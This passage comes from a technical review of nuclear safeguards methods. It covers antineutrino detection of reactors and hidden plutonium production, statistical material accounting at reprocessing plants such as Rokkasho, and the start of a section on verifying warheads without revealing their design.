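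*Analysis of CONUS+ run 2* (Ackermann, Bonet and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment's second run, which used three germanium crystals with 5.6 kg of active mass, 20.7 m from a 3.6 GW core. The detectors counted 1,565 ± 155 scattering events, against a theoretical expectation of 1,701 ± 198. The small uncertainty depends on a detailed model of the background, which fitted the data poorly in two of the three crystals. Simply subtracting the spectrum with the reactor off from the spectrum with it on gives 1,318 ± 403 events, or 3.3 standard deviations. This uncertainty is larger because the reactor was off for so little of the run. The signal is clear, but inspectors who distrusted the background model would have a much less precise measurement.

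The advantage in size has also yet to appear. CONUS+ recorded about 1.2 events per kilogram per day. The plastic prototype's simulated rate is about 1.0, at a greater distance from a weaker reactor, so its rate per kilogram is higher after adjusting for flux. The hundredfold gain remains mostly theoretical because most recoils in the germanium fall below the instrument's threshold of 140 to 170 electronvolts.

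Coherent scattering could still detect antineutrinos that inverse beta decay cannot. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium, it emits two antineutrinos with energies of at most 1.26 and 0.72 MeV, too low for inverse beta decay. Cogswell and Huber (2016) calculated that inspectors with some tens of kilograms of a suitable detector, 25 m from a breeder reactor, could use these antineutrinos to determine whether it contained a uranium blanket for making plutonium. But a 1.26 MeV antineutrino can give a germanium nucleus no more than about 47 electronvolts, and only part of that becomes measurable charge, so the detector's threshold would have to be far below the one CONUS+ has achieved.

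Reactors still emit a faint signal after they shut down, because some fragments decay over months or years. Abrahão and colleagues measured it at Chooz in 2017, during periods when both cores were off and a third of one core's fuel had moved to a cooling pool. In 17.2 days of usable data, the near detector recorded 106 ± 18 events above background in the energy range where they expected the signal, against a prediction of 88 ± 7. In simulations, 56 per cent of the signal came from fuel still in the cores and 44 per cent from the pools.

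This is the first quantitative measurement of spent fuel's contribution to the antineutrino signal, and it agrees with theory. But its precision of 17 per cent falls well short of what inspectors need. Two spent assemblies contain roughly one significant quantity of plutonium, and the cores alone hold 410 assemblies, so removing two would hardly change the total.

### Where simulations find a use for inspectors

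Small reactors are better suited to this monitoring because 8 kg of plutonium is a larger share of what they contain. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simulated heavy-water reactor with 40 megawatts (MW) of heat, which makes about 10 kg of weapons-grade plutonium in a year at full power. Inspectors watch it for nine months. In the tenth, the reactor shuts down and they lose access until it is closed and running again. The core should hold 8 kg of plutonium, but the operator might have replaced it with fresh fuel. The gap breaks the record from seals and cameras, and restoring that record would be expensive and intrusive. A detector with five tonnes of scintillator 20 m away could show with 90 per cent confidence within seven days whether the operator had swapped the core. After 90 days, it would measure the plutonium content to within 1.2 kg.

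Ninety days matches the three-month goal for plutonium in spent fuel. Large power reactors are harder to monitor because their cores hold several hundred kilograms of plutonium. Antineutrinos could measure that plutonium to within 1 or 2 per cent, better than any other practical method, but the error would still be close to a significant quantity. Some new designs may need the method anyway. A molten-salt reactor, for example, has no fuel assemblies to count, so inspectors need another way to check its fuel, and measuring the entire core would provide one.

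North Korea declared one campaign of plutonium separation, but the IAEA's samples pointed to three, and the mismatch grew into a crisis in 1994. Christensen and colleagues (2015) simulated what antineutrinos from the waste could have shown. The liquid left over after separation contains strontium-90, a long-lived fission product whose decay product emits antineutrinos with energies just above the detection threshold. Waste from one complete core of the country's small reactor, which corresponds to about 8 kg of plutonium, would be detectable from 25 m with one to two tonne-years of data, meaning one tonne of detector for one to two years. From 100 m, it would take 50 to 200 tonne-years, because the operating reactor nearby adds its own antineutrinos. The method could therefore have helped clarify how much plutonium North Korea had separated, but only if the country had let inspectors bring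 a detector very close to the suspected waste.

Fusion plants need no uranium, but their intense neutrons could turn hidden uranium into plutonium, a problem inspectors have not yet had to face. Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025), in *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, simulated a plant with 1,500 MW of fusion power whose operator mixes millimetre-sized uranium particles into the blanket, the layer that captures the neutrons. This would make 8.5 to 9.6 kg of plutonium in one month, depending on the type of blanket. Some of the uranium would also split, adding 60 to 85 MW of fission power.

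The study assumes a one-tonne plastic detector 25 m from the plant, with an efficiency of 25 per cent. By the rate formula, the detector would record about 20 fission antineutrinos a day for the weaker signal, the same as the assumed cosmic-ray background, and the excess would be unmistakable after a month. Activated materials in the plant, mainly lithium-8 and fluorine-20, also emit antineutrinos, but their spectrum differs in shape from that of fission antineutrinos.

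Slow plutonium production is harder to detect. Glaser and colleagues calculated how much plutonium could go undetected if the detector had at least a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The smallest detectable production rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the observing time, but the total an operator could make undetected grows in proportion to that square root. For a lead-lithium blanket, the undetectable total is 0.9 kg in a month and 3.7 kg in a year, and it reaches 8 kg only after 1,609 days. For a molten-salt blanket, which makes more plutonium per fission and has a stronger background of its own, it reaches 8 kg after 237 days. Antineutrinos alone could not rule out slow production in such a plant.

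### Hidden reactors at a distance

All of these uses require the operator to let a detector in. A detector abroad would not need the operator's consent, because antineutrinos cross borders, but fewer of them reach it the farther it is from the reactor.

The heavy-water reactor in the simulation needs about 3 × 10^25 fissions to make 8 kg of plutonium. The rate formula gives about 25,000 antineutrino interactions over that time in a tonne of water 20 m away. A thousand tonnes would register about 100 interactions at 10 km, one at 100 km and 0.01 at 1,000 km. Running the reactor more slowly would not change these figures, since they depend on the total number of fissions. The actual counts would be lower because antineutrinos change type as they travel, and at long distances roughly half arrive as types that inverse beta decay cannot detect.

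Bernstein and colleagues calculated that ruling out a 50 MW reactor, a typical size for plutonium production, within 1,000 km in one year would take a detector containing 335,000 tonnes of water. They assumed perfect efficiency and no background, and required three expected events because the chance of recording none would then be e^−3, or 5 per cent.

Real detectors also receive antineutrinos from the world's hundreds of power reactors, which no shielding or purer material can remove. Signal and background both grow with the mass of the detector and the time it runs, but only the signal shrinks with distance. Without background, doubling the distance requires four times the mass. Where background dominates, it requires sixteen times the mass, because the signal has to stand out against random variation in a much larger count. The review gives these requirements for detecting a 50 MW reactor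 at three standard deviations in places with few, more and many reactors around them:

| Distance | 170 background events a year* | 2,080 a year* | 28,000 a year* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1,000 t for 1 month | 1,000 t for 1 month | 1,000 t for 4 months |
| 20 km | 1,000 t for 5 months | 1,000 t for 8 months | 5,000 t for 1 year |
| 50 km | 10,000 t for 1 year | 100,000 t for 8 months | 1,000,000 t for 11 months |
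| 100 km | 100,000 t for 1 year | 1,000,000 t for 1 year | Over 1,000,000 t or 1 year |
| 200 km | 1,000,000 t for 10 months | Over 1,000,000 t or 1 year | Over 1,000,000 t or 1 year |

*In a detector of 100,000 tonnes.

Hyper-Kamiokande, a physics experiment under construction in Japan, will have an active mass of just under 200,000 tonnes, Benevides Rodrigues and colleagues report in their 2026 paper. A detector that size, built deep underground where the antineutrino background is among the lowest on Earth, could find a 50 MW reactor about 100 km away. In a region with as many reactors as western Europe, even a million-tonne detector could find one only within about 50 km. Japan's KamLAND detector, with about a thousand tonnes, registered reactors more than 100 km away, but those were known commercial plants producing gigawatts of heat.

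Even the first of these detectors has not been built. The WATCHMAN collaboration planned a thousand-tonne detector in the Boulby mine in northern England, 25 km from the Hartlepool power station, and expected data from about 2025. After that effort, the Boulby laboratory was planning a 30-tonne test detector, with a thousand-tonne one to follow (Kneale and Li, 2024, *Summary of the 16th Applied Antineutrino Physics Workshop 2023*).

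A distant detector would miss half of the routes to a bomb. Enrichment involves almost no fission, so the detector would pick up nothing from a hidden enrichment plant of the kind Iraq was working towards. Satellites can also look for the heat that a 50 MW reactor has to release, but they need a hint about where to look and depend on the weather, and an operator can mask or disperse the heat. An antineutrino detector monitors its whole surroundings all the time, which makes distant monitoring attractive despite the size of the detector it requires.

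### Direction and explosions

If a detector could tell where each antineutrino came from, it could exclude those from known reactors. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that monitoring beyond 200 km will require this ability. In inverse beta decay, the neutron tends to start off in the antineutrino's direction of travel, but with a spread of about 26 degrees. It then collides some 17 times before it is slow enough for a nucleus to absorb it, so the point of capture gives only a weak indication of where the antineutrino came from.

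Crow, Dornfest and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Angular Sensitivity of Segmented Antineutrino Detectors for Reactor Monitoring*, tested how many events a detector needs to tell which direction the antineutrinos came from. The conventional formula divides the position error by the square root of the number of events, and it can predict a resolution of around 10 degrees from a few tens of events. They instead simulated the pattern of neutron captures for every possible direction and looked for the one closest to the data. They found that an angular resolution means little below about 30 events. Their simulation left out backgrounds, so a real detector would need more. The water detector that registers three events a year from 1,000 km away would take ten years to collect 30.

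Antineutrinos can also strike electrons. This reaction preserves their direction better, but in water or oil it yields about a fifth as many events, and each event produces only a single flash, which is much harder to tell from background.

Nuclear explosions pose the same problem, but over a few seconds instead of a year. Seismic stations already detect explosions of about a kiloton anywhere in the world, but they cannot show directly whether a small blast at an old test site involved fission. Benevides Rodrigues and colleagues propose using the absence of antineutrinos as reassurance. The United States sets off chemical explosions of up to about 10 tonnes of TNT equivalent at its Nevada site, partly to improve the monitoring of nuclear tests, and other countries sometimes question what happens there. A nearby detector would record for ten seconds after the blast, long enough to catch nearly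 half the interactions from a fission explosion. If it registered nothing, its operators could state with 95 per cent confidence that the fission yield was below a certain limit. Keeping the detector separate from the experiment would help protect sensitive details.

By one calculation, about 10 tonnes of detector placed 20 m from an explosion with a 10-tonne yield could show that the yield did not come entirely from fission. Showing that fission contributed less than 1 per cent would take a few thousand tonnes at about 10 m, barely outside the zone where the blast crushes the rock. Covering the whole Nevada site from one place, at distances of around 100 km, would take more than a million tonnes. The method would not work for the tests that cause most suspicion. Subcritical experiments use chemical explosives on plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the yield that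 separates a permitted experiment from a forbidden one can be less than a gram. Even a yield limit of one kilogram would need some 500,000 tonnes of detector.

### What a better design could change

The detector masses required at long range show how much an oracle could gain from background rejection alone. If the perfect detector needs 335,000 tonnes at 1,000 km, inverse-square scaling gives about 3,400 tonnes at 100 km and 13,000 tonnes at 200 km. The review's realistic figures for a year's observation in the quietest location are 100,000 and roughly 800,000 tonnes, so perfect rejection would reduce the mass by a factor of about 30 at 100 km and 60 at 200 km. The comparison is rough, because the two calculations use different statistical tests and the loss from changes of type varies with distance. It still gives an upper limit on the gain from better background rejection, and much of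 that gain depends on measuring direction. If an oracle designed a detector that recorded the neutron's very first movement, the detector could exclude most antineutrinos from reactors elsewhere, because a cone of 26 degrees around one direction covers only 5 per cent of the sky. It would also lose some of the signal, because the reaction itself spreads the neutrons' directions and no instrument can narrow that spread.

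Close to a reactor, better background rejection would bring more immediate benefits. Inspectors could use smaller detectors, put them above ground and get answers sooner. Much of this can come from analysis. In simulations of the plastic prototype, event selection rules cut the background from 9,324 events a day to 356, and they need no change to the hardware once the bars are in place. Cheaper plastic and light sensors would also help, because an inspectorate's budget has to cover many instruments at many sites.

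Predicting the antineutrino spectrum is perhaps the task best suited to an oracle. In 2011 two new calculations raised the expected detection rate from reactors by about 6 per cent, so earlier measurements that had seemed to agree with theory now fell short of it. Physicists considered both an unknown type of neutrino and faults in the nuclear data as explanations. A 6 per cent error matters to inspectors because it is twice the effect of shifting a tenth of the fissions to plutonium. Uncertainty about the spectrum also accounts for most of the 7.4 per cent error in the prediction for the faint signal at Chooz, chiefly because the decay of praseodymium-144 is hard to model. Glaser and colleagues had no measurements for uranium split by the fastest fusion neutrons and relied on calculation. An oracle could improve such calculations without building anything, and physicists could check the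 results against existing reactors, whose fuel and power they know.

None of this would change the flux or the cross-section. The weak nuclear force fixes the chance that an antineutrino interacts with a proton, and the amount of plutonium a reactor makes largely fixes the number of antineutrinos it emits, so detecting more events requires more protons or a detector closer to the reactor. Even if an oracle solved every problem with detecting antineutrinos by coherent scattering and gained the full hundredfold advantage per kilogram, replacing the 335,000 tonnes of water would still take more than 3,000 tonnes of germanium, many times the world's annual production.

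## Material accounting at plants that process plutonium and uranium

Inspectors can use antineutrinos to estimate how much plutonium a reactor core holds, but they need other methods once a reprocessing plant has cut up the spent fuel and dissolved it in nitric acid. The plutonium then moves through tanks, pipes and extraction columns behind thick shielding, and it cannot be counted the way fuel assemblies can. Safeguards specialists call such plants bulk-handling facilities, a term that also covers factories that make fuel from plutonium powder and plants that enrich uranium gas. At all of these facilities, control of the material depends on measurements and calculations.

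### Why the books never balance

The operator divides the plant into areas and draws up a balance for each one over a fixed period, traditionally a year:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends the year with 130 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg. Nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the 20 kg left the plant secretly or was never there.

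Powder clings to equipment and settles in cracks, and solution stays behind in pipes and pumps. Some plutonium leaves with the waste, in sludges and in the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel, where it is hard to measure. A little is lost because plutonium-241 decays into americium. Above all, measurement errors grow with the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant.

Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, describe the errors with a standard formula:

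measured value = true value × (1 + *S* + *R*)

*R* is random error, which differs from one measurement to the next, and *S* is systematic error, which stays the same until somebody recalibrates the instrument. Averaging a hundred measurements reduces *R* to a tenth of its value for a single measurement but leaves *S* unchanged.

### A plant that separates eight tonnes a year

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium. If the uncertainty of its annual balance is 1 per cent, the material unaccounted for (MUF) has a standard deviation of 80 kg. Even if nothing is missing, MUF will then be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about a third of years.

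Inspectors therefore need a threshold for raising an alarm. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, they have to set it 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at 132 kg. If the true loss is exactly 132 kg, MUF will pass the threshold only half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

smallest loss detectable with 95 per cent probability = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

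That is about 33 significant quantities. A loss of one significant quantity would raise the alarm with a probability of 6 per cent, hardly more than the 5 per cent for no loss. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with the same detection and false-alarm probabilities would require a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the year's plutonium.

The same arithmetic is less discouraging for uranium. An enrichment plant that takes in 1,400 tonnes of natural uranium a year handles about 10 tonnes of uranium-235. The uranium is only weakly radioactive and arrives in cylinders that the operator can weigh. If the balance is good to 0.2 per cent, the smallest detectable loss is 66 kg, just under the significant quantity of 75 kg. At a plant ten times larger, the smallest detectable loss would be nearly nine significant quantities. The greater worry at enrichment plants is that the operator might use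 the centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can check for that by entering the centrifuge halls at short notice and measuring gamma rays from the pipes.

### Miller's critique

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the plutonium calculation in 1990, when Rokkasho was still a plan. He took the 1 per cent uncertainty that the IAEA then expected of reprocessing plants and found that a loss would have to exceed 246 kg before inspectors could be 95 per cent sure it had happened. Lyman revisited the argument for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005).

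The IAEA had recognized the problem and used a relaxed standard, the "accountancy verification goal", which multiplied a plant's throughput by its measurement uncertainty and by 3.29, as in the calculation above. The standard therefore required only what existing instruments could achieve. The IAEA dropped it from its revised criteria in 1991. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspected that the change also concealed how poorly conventional accounting performed.

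Miller wrote that his conclusion would change if operators reduced measurement error in the chemical process area, calculated the plant's material balance every week, and measured plutonium in waste more accurately. In theory, weekly balances look the most promising.

### What more frequent balances gain

In a working year of 50 weeks, the eight-tonne plant handles 160 kg of plutonium a week. One per cent of that is 1.6 kg, and 3.29 times 1.6 kg is 5.3 kg, so a single weekly balance could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity.

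With fifty tests a year and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent. To keep the yearly rate at 5 per cent, inspectors would have to lower the rate for each test to about 0.1 per cent. That would raise the multiplier from 3.29 to about 4.7 and the detectable loss to 7.6 kg, which still meets the goal.

The stock inside the plant is a larger obstacle. Cleaning out a big plant and measuring everything takes about a week, which is too long to do weekly. In near-real-time accounting, the operator instead estimates the stock while the plant runs. Most of the plutonium is in tanks, where instruments can follow the level and technicians can take samples. The rest is in columns and evaporators, where the operator has to rely on models. If the operator knows an in-process stock of 300 kg to within 1 per cent, each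 estimate has an error of 3 kg. A weekly balance needs two such estimates, so its standard deviation is √(1.6² + 3² + 3²), or 4.5 kg, and the detectable sudden loss rises to about 21 kg. Estimates from the 1980s for large plants ranged from about 15 to 30 kg.

Slow losses need a different kind of test. Stock errors mostly cancel over time because each closing stock is also the next opening stock. If the operator overstates the stock by 3 kg one Friday, that week's MUF is 3 kg too low and the next week's is 3 kg too high. A sequential test corrects each new MUF using the earlier ones and keeps a running total. The usual choice is Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for general quality control. The total starts at zero, grows when a corrected MUF exceeds a small allowance, shrinks when it does not, and never falls below zero. Inspectors raise an alarm when the total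 passes a limit.

If somebody removes 1 kg a week, no single weekly balance would reveal it. After 50 weeks the loss is 50 kg, while random errors in the measured flows have added up to only 1.6 × √50, or about 11 kg, so the loss stands out.

Systematic error limits this gain. If the instrument at the plant's input is wrong by 0.5 per cent, it creates an apparent gain or loss of 0.8 kg every week, or 40 kg a year. A steady removal of 0.8 kg a week would look the same as such a loss, however often the operator balanced the books. Inspectors can still detect a change in the weekly drift, but only if they have an earlier period in which they are sure no plutonium was diverted. Monthly recalibration would also help. If the twelve calibration errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the yearly error would fall from 40 kg to about 12 kg. Recalibration would not remove an error in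 the reference standard itself.

### The IAEA's answer

IAEA officials have maintained that inspectors can safeguard large reprocessing plants, because accounting is only part of the system. In *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009), a review of the work at Rokkasho, Michael Ehinger of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the consultant Shirley Johnson write that specialists always knew the measurements were too insensitive to detect the diversion of one significant quantity statistically. The IAEA therefore added a programme to confirm that the plant operates as its owner has declared.

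The programme relies on the fact that plutonium has to leave by some physical route. Early in the process it is so dilute that 8 kg would be spread through thousands of litres of intensely radioactive liquid. Inspectors studied the plant's design during construction to find such routes, and instruments now track liquid levels in the main tanks. Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Inspectors can also visit at short notice and take samples from places they choose.

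Cameras and level gauges are a reasonable answer to a statistical problem, because they do not become less sensitive as the year's throughput grows. But inspectors have to judge, rather than calculate, whether the combined system has a 95 per cent chance of revealing a loss of 8 kg, since that depends on whether they have thought of every route by which material could leave. More than a thousand pipes and other lines pass through the shielding of a large plant, and radiation keeps inspectors out of most of it once operation begins. Lyman adds that the team that developed Rokkasho's safeguards considered full cooperation from the operator and the state the most important reason for the safeguards' success. Inspectors could not count on that cooperation from a government that wanted to divert plutonium.

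### Tokai and Sellafield

At Japan's older plutonium plants at Tokai, an unexplained difference lasted for years. In a fuel factory that opened in 1988, powder stuck to the equipment inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. By 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the trapped powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the gloveboxes cut open, and the operator resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. After spending $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, the operator announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg.

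In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the reprocessing plant on the same site had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than reactor operators had calculated was in the fuel they sent, a shortfall of almost 3 per cent. A few months later the government assigned 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes and 29 kg to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

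A feed pipe in the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, England, leaked for eight months before accountants noticed an anomaly in March 2005, and confirming the cause took another month. By then, about 83 cubic metres of solution carrying an estimated 190 kg of plutonium had escaped into a shielded cell. A joint paper by the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accounting at Thorp in 2001 as "fully operational". Lyman concluded that this claim was a bluff. That may be too harsh, because the broken pipe led to the tank where the plant first measures its plutonium accurately. Any solution lost before that tank shows up only as a shortfall against the reactor operators' calculations. Even so, 190 kg is more than twenty significant quantities, and European inspectors had their own access to the plant's data.

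These episodes show that real balances are worse than textbook ones and that finding an innocent explanation can take years, but none is evidence of diversion. Inspectors who tolerate such delays would also give that time to an operator who had diverted material.

### What engineers learned at Rokkasho

Tokai's operators had to add safeguards to a finished plant. Ehinger and Johnson report that engineers studied near-real-time accounting from 1978 but put it into use only in 1991. Inspectors found the software hard to use, and the operator could not supply reliable figures for its own measurement errors. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the standard deviation of MUF and so tell whether a given MUF is alarming.

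Planning for safeguards at Rokkasho began before construction, but the IAEA still ran into unexpected problems. Engineers measure the volume in the plant's input tank by bubbling air through tubes and recording the pressure. They had fitted sheaths around the tubes for stability, but during tests air collected under the sheaths and distorted the readings, so the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. The fault affected the plant's first accurate measurement and would have biased every material balance in the same direction.

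Some problems in material accounting need more than better statistics. The operator built scale models of the extraction columns and the plutonium evaporator to learn how much the real equipment holds at a given moment. The sampling system could not draw from enough tanks at once for a proper monthly stocktaking, so inspectors verify part of the stock about three times a month. Inspectors also need to be sure that a sample comes from the tank on its label, so the IAEA developed a system to track the sample bottles.

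### What a better instrument buys

Existing instruments have smaller errors than the 1 per cent in Miller's calculation. The usual method for input solutions measures how strongly they absorb X-rays and which X-rays they give off. For plutonium its random error is about 0.8 per cent and its systematic error 0.5 per cent. At the output, both errors are about 0.3 per cent. Over a year the random errors in hundreds of batches almost cancel out. In the eight-tonne plant, systematic errors of 40 kg at the input and 24 kg at the output combine to 47 kg, and the detectable loss is about 153 kg. This leaves out errors in measuring stock and waste.

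Cipiti, Flores and Havrilla (2012), in *Systems Analysis of hiRX for Improved Reprocessing Safeguards*, simulated the effect of a more precise X-ray instrument, which excites the sample with a single wavelength and so sees almost no background. They assumed that it would reduce both errors to 0.1 per cent. Their computer model of a reprocessing plant drew up a plutonium balance every eight hours and applied Page's test. They then removed 8 kg at different speeds and ran each case 100 times:

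| Duration of the loss | Existing instruments | New instrument at input and output | New instrument at two more tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 hours | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 hours | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| 600 hours | 24% | 65% | 98% |
| 1,200 hours | 21% | 33% | 75% |

The gain is largest for losses that last days or a few weeks, and much smaller for the slowest losses. The 0.1 per cent figure was a hope based on laboratory tests with simulated fuel solutions, and the instrument had not yet run in a working plant. Cipiti and colleagues also assumed that models could estimate the plutonium in the extraction columns to within 10 per cent.

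*Open-Source Software for Material Accountancy Analysis* (Shoman and Moosir, 2023) presents a free program that calculates material unaccounted for (MUF) and runs the usual tests on it. The program also lists how much each measurement contributes to the total error, so designers can more easily see which instrument is worth improving first.

### Machine learning on a simulated plant

Precise laboratory analysis is slow and expensive, so researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States asked whether machine learning could do as well with cheaper, less exact sensors. The idea was to train neural networks on a plant's normal behaviour to predict what each part should produce next. If plutonium went missing, the measurements would stop matching the predictions. A second algorithm classified the mismatches as normal or abnormal, and many abnormal ones close together triggered an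 alarm.

Shoman and Cipiti (2020), in *Advances in Machine Learning for Safeguarding a PUREX Reprocessing Facility*, tried this on a simulated plant that uses PUREX, the standard chemical process for separating plutonium. They gave every measurement a random and a systematic error of 1 per cent and removed one significant quantity over different lengths of time. At first the networks did much worse than Page's test. The researchers traced this to systematic error. One sensor might read 1 per cent high and another 2 per cent low, and the networks compare sensors with one another, so the mismatch hid the loss. They then simulated cross-calibration, in which technicians adjust the sensors against each other until all have the same bias:

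| Duration of the loss, in balance periods | Page's test, before | Machine learning, before | Page's test, after | Machine learning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 84% | 100% |
| 1 | 62% | 7% | 74% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 4% | 45% | 100% |
| 2 | 23% | 5% | 33% | 99% |

The sensors can be inaccurate as long as they are all wrong by the same amount. If every instrument reads 1 per cent high, the extra plutonium recorded at the input cancels the extra at the output. In principle an ordinary balance should benefit too, and here it did, though much less. Shoman and colleagues, who found no significant gain for the conventional test in their later study, think the difference between the methods probably comes from how each is implemented. A conventional test redesigned for cross-calibrated sensors might therefore reduce that difference.

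The baseline networks in the later study trained on 100 simulated years of operation, far more than any real plant could provide, and their performance on subtle losses fell sharply when they had less data. The simulations used masses of radioactive isotopes in place of the gamma-ray signals that real sensors would record. After a disturbance such as a leak or a damaged component, the predictions did not return to their earlier accuracy, so operators would have to retrain the networks. Shoman and colleagues expected a network trained for one plant to work poorly at another, and thought it unlikely that machine learning would replace conventional accounting soon.

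In *New Approaches Utilizing Process Monitoring Data and Machine Learning*, a presentation to the US National Academies, Cipiti and Shoman (2021) called material accounting a "less promising" use of machine learning than the review of images and text, where the technique had already been shown to work. They also worried that inspectors could not see why a neural network had raised an alarm.

More recent work concentrates on filtering noise and finding where a loss began. *Enhancing Nuclear Safeguards with Time Series Sketching-Based Nuclear Material Loss Tracking* presents MALTS, a deep-learning method from a project funded by the American energy research agency ARPA-E. MALTS compresses the stream of sensor data into a simplified outline, which filters out noise and speeds up the analysis enough for real-time use. A model that handles both images and text then uses the plant's flow diagram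 to order the suspicious sensors, and the one furthest upstream marks the likely origin. In tests, MALTS identified losses that were not in its training data. It also partly answers the complaint about unexplained alarms, because it gives inspectors a place to check. However, filtering noise does not remove calibration bias, the error that made the first Sandia networks fail.

### What better answers could change

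If the error in a single annual balance is normally distributed and of known size, comparing the balance with a threshold is the most powerful way to detect a loss at a given false-alarm rate. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson proved the underlying theorem in 1933. Better detection requires smaller errors or additional information, such as the sequence of balances over time or signals from other sensors.

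An oracle could probably help most by reducing systematic error. If it designed instruments that cut this error to 0.1 per cent at both the input and the output, the detectable yearly loss in the eight-tonne plant would fall from about 153 kg to 37 kg. Reaching 8 kg would take about 0.02 per cent at each point and negligible error in stock and waste. Mass spectrometry, the best current laboratory method, gets below 0.1 per cent but is too laborious for every batch. No known law of physics rules out 0.02 per cent, whereas the weak interaction does rule out small long-range antineutrino detectors. The obstacles are chemical and practical, because a sample has to represent a whole tank and the reference material has to be more exact than the instrument.

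Calibration may be cheaper. An oracle could work out how to give sensors across a plant the same bias, even though one measures radioactive fuel solution and another pure plutonium nitrate. It could also design equipment that traps less powder, tanks that technicians can sample simultaneously, and evaporators whose contents they can measure directly. Ehinger and Johnson's account suggests that such improvements help most when made before construction, so plants already running have little to gain.

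Designers could also reduce the amount of plutonium covered by each balance. A plant that separated 300 kg a year with 1 per cent uncertainty could detect a loss of about 10 kg, close to the goal. Ten plants separating 0.8 tonnes each, with independently calibrated instruments, would have a combined standard deviation of 25 kg, compared with 80 kg for one plant separating the same total. Building and inspecting ten plants would cost more than building and inspecting one.

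## Verifying warheads without revealing their design

Inspectors may sample the plutonium in a civil plant because its form and composition are not secret. They could not do the same with a warhead, because measurements detailed enough to prove that an object is a real warhead would probably also reveal its design.

Past treaties avoided this difficulty by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry warheads, which are large and easy to identify. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, point out that this method misses shorter-range weapons. The US government estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of them, and many of their launchers can also fire conventional weapons. A treaty that covered every warhead, including those in storage, would have to verify the warheads themselves. If it required states to dismantle some, a dishonest state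 could hand over convincing dummies and keep the real weapons. The inspector therefore needs proof that the object in a container is a warhead, but the owner cannot let anyone see inside, because the design would help its rivals and any state that wanted a bomb of its own.

### Attributes and templates

Specialists have worked on two kinds of test since the 1990s. In an attribute test, both sides agree on properties that a warhead should have, and an instrument shows whether the object has them. Russia, the United States and the IAEA developed such a test between 1996 and 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. It checked only whether an object contained plutonium, whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum and whether its mix of isotopes met agreed limits.

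An attribute test does not need a secret reference object. Its weakness, according to Glaser, Barak and Goldston in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), is that the owner knows the thresholds and therefore exactly which substitutions will pass. For example, if a component contained twice the agreed minimum of plutonium, the owner could remove nearly half the plutonium and the component would still pass.

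A template test records a detailed fingerprint of an object, such as the pattern of radiation that passes through it, and compares it with the fingerprint of a reference item that the inspector accepts as genuine. The test can distinguish between types of warhead and reveal missing material. But the fingerprint contains much of the information the owner wants to protect, and someone has to confirm that the reference item is genuine.

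### One device, two suspicious users

The usual way to protect the data is an information barrier, a device that measures the secret object, analyses the result internally and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. Both sides have to trust it. Certification assures the host, the state that owns the warhead, that the device cannot leak secrets, and authentication assures the inspector that the light reflects a genuine measurement.

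Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, ask who should supply the inspection device and who should hold it last before an inspection. Researchers on most projects conclude that the host will supply it, which makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely difficult. The host could build in a hidden switch that makes the device show a green light for any object, and the inspector could not take the device apart afterwards because it would have handled secret data.

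Testing the device beforehand would not rule out a hidden switch. If the switch responded to only one pattern of 64 binary digits, an inspector trying a million patterns a second would need about 290,000 years, on average, to find it.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser think it may be easier to start with a device supplied by the inspector. In their scheme, the host takes custody of the device, tests it and uses it to measure the warheads in the inspectors' presence, inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals. The host then commits to the results without revealing them. It now owns the device and can run any test on it, including destructive ones, and it releases the results only when satisfied. A rigged device could still encode other information about the warheads in its sequence of green and red lights. However, 25 results can carry at most 25 bits, and a host that knew its warheads were genuine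 would notice an unexpected red light before releasing anything.

### Proof by complement

Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a method that would never record the secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s.

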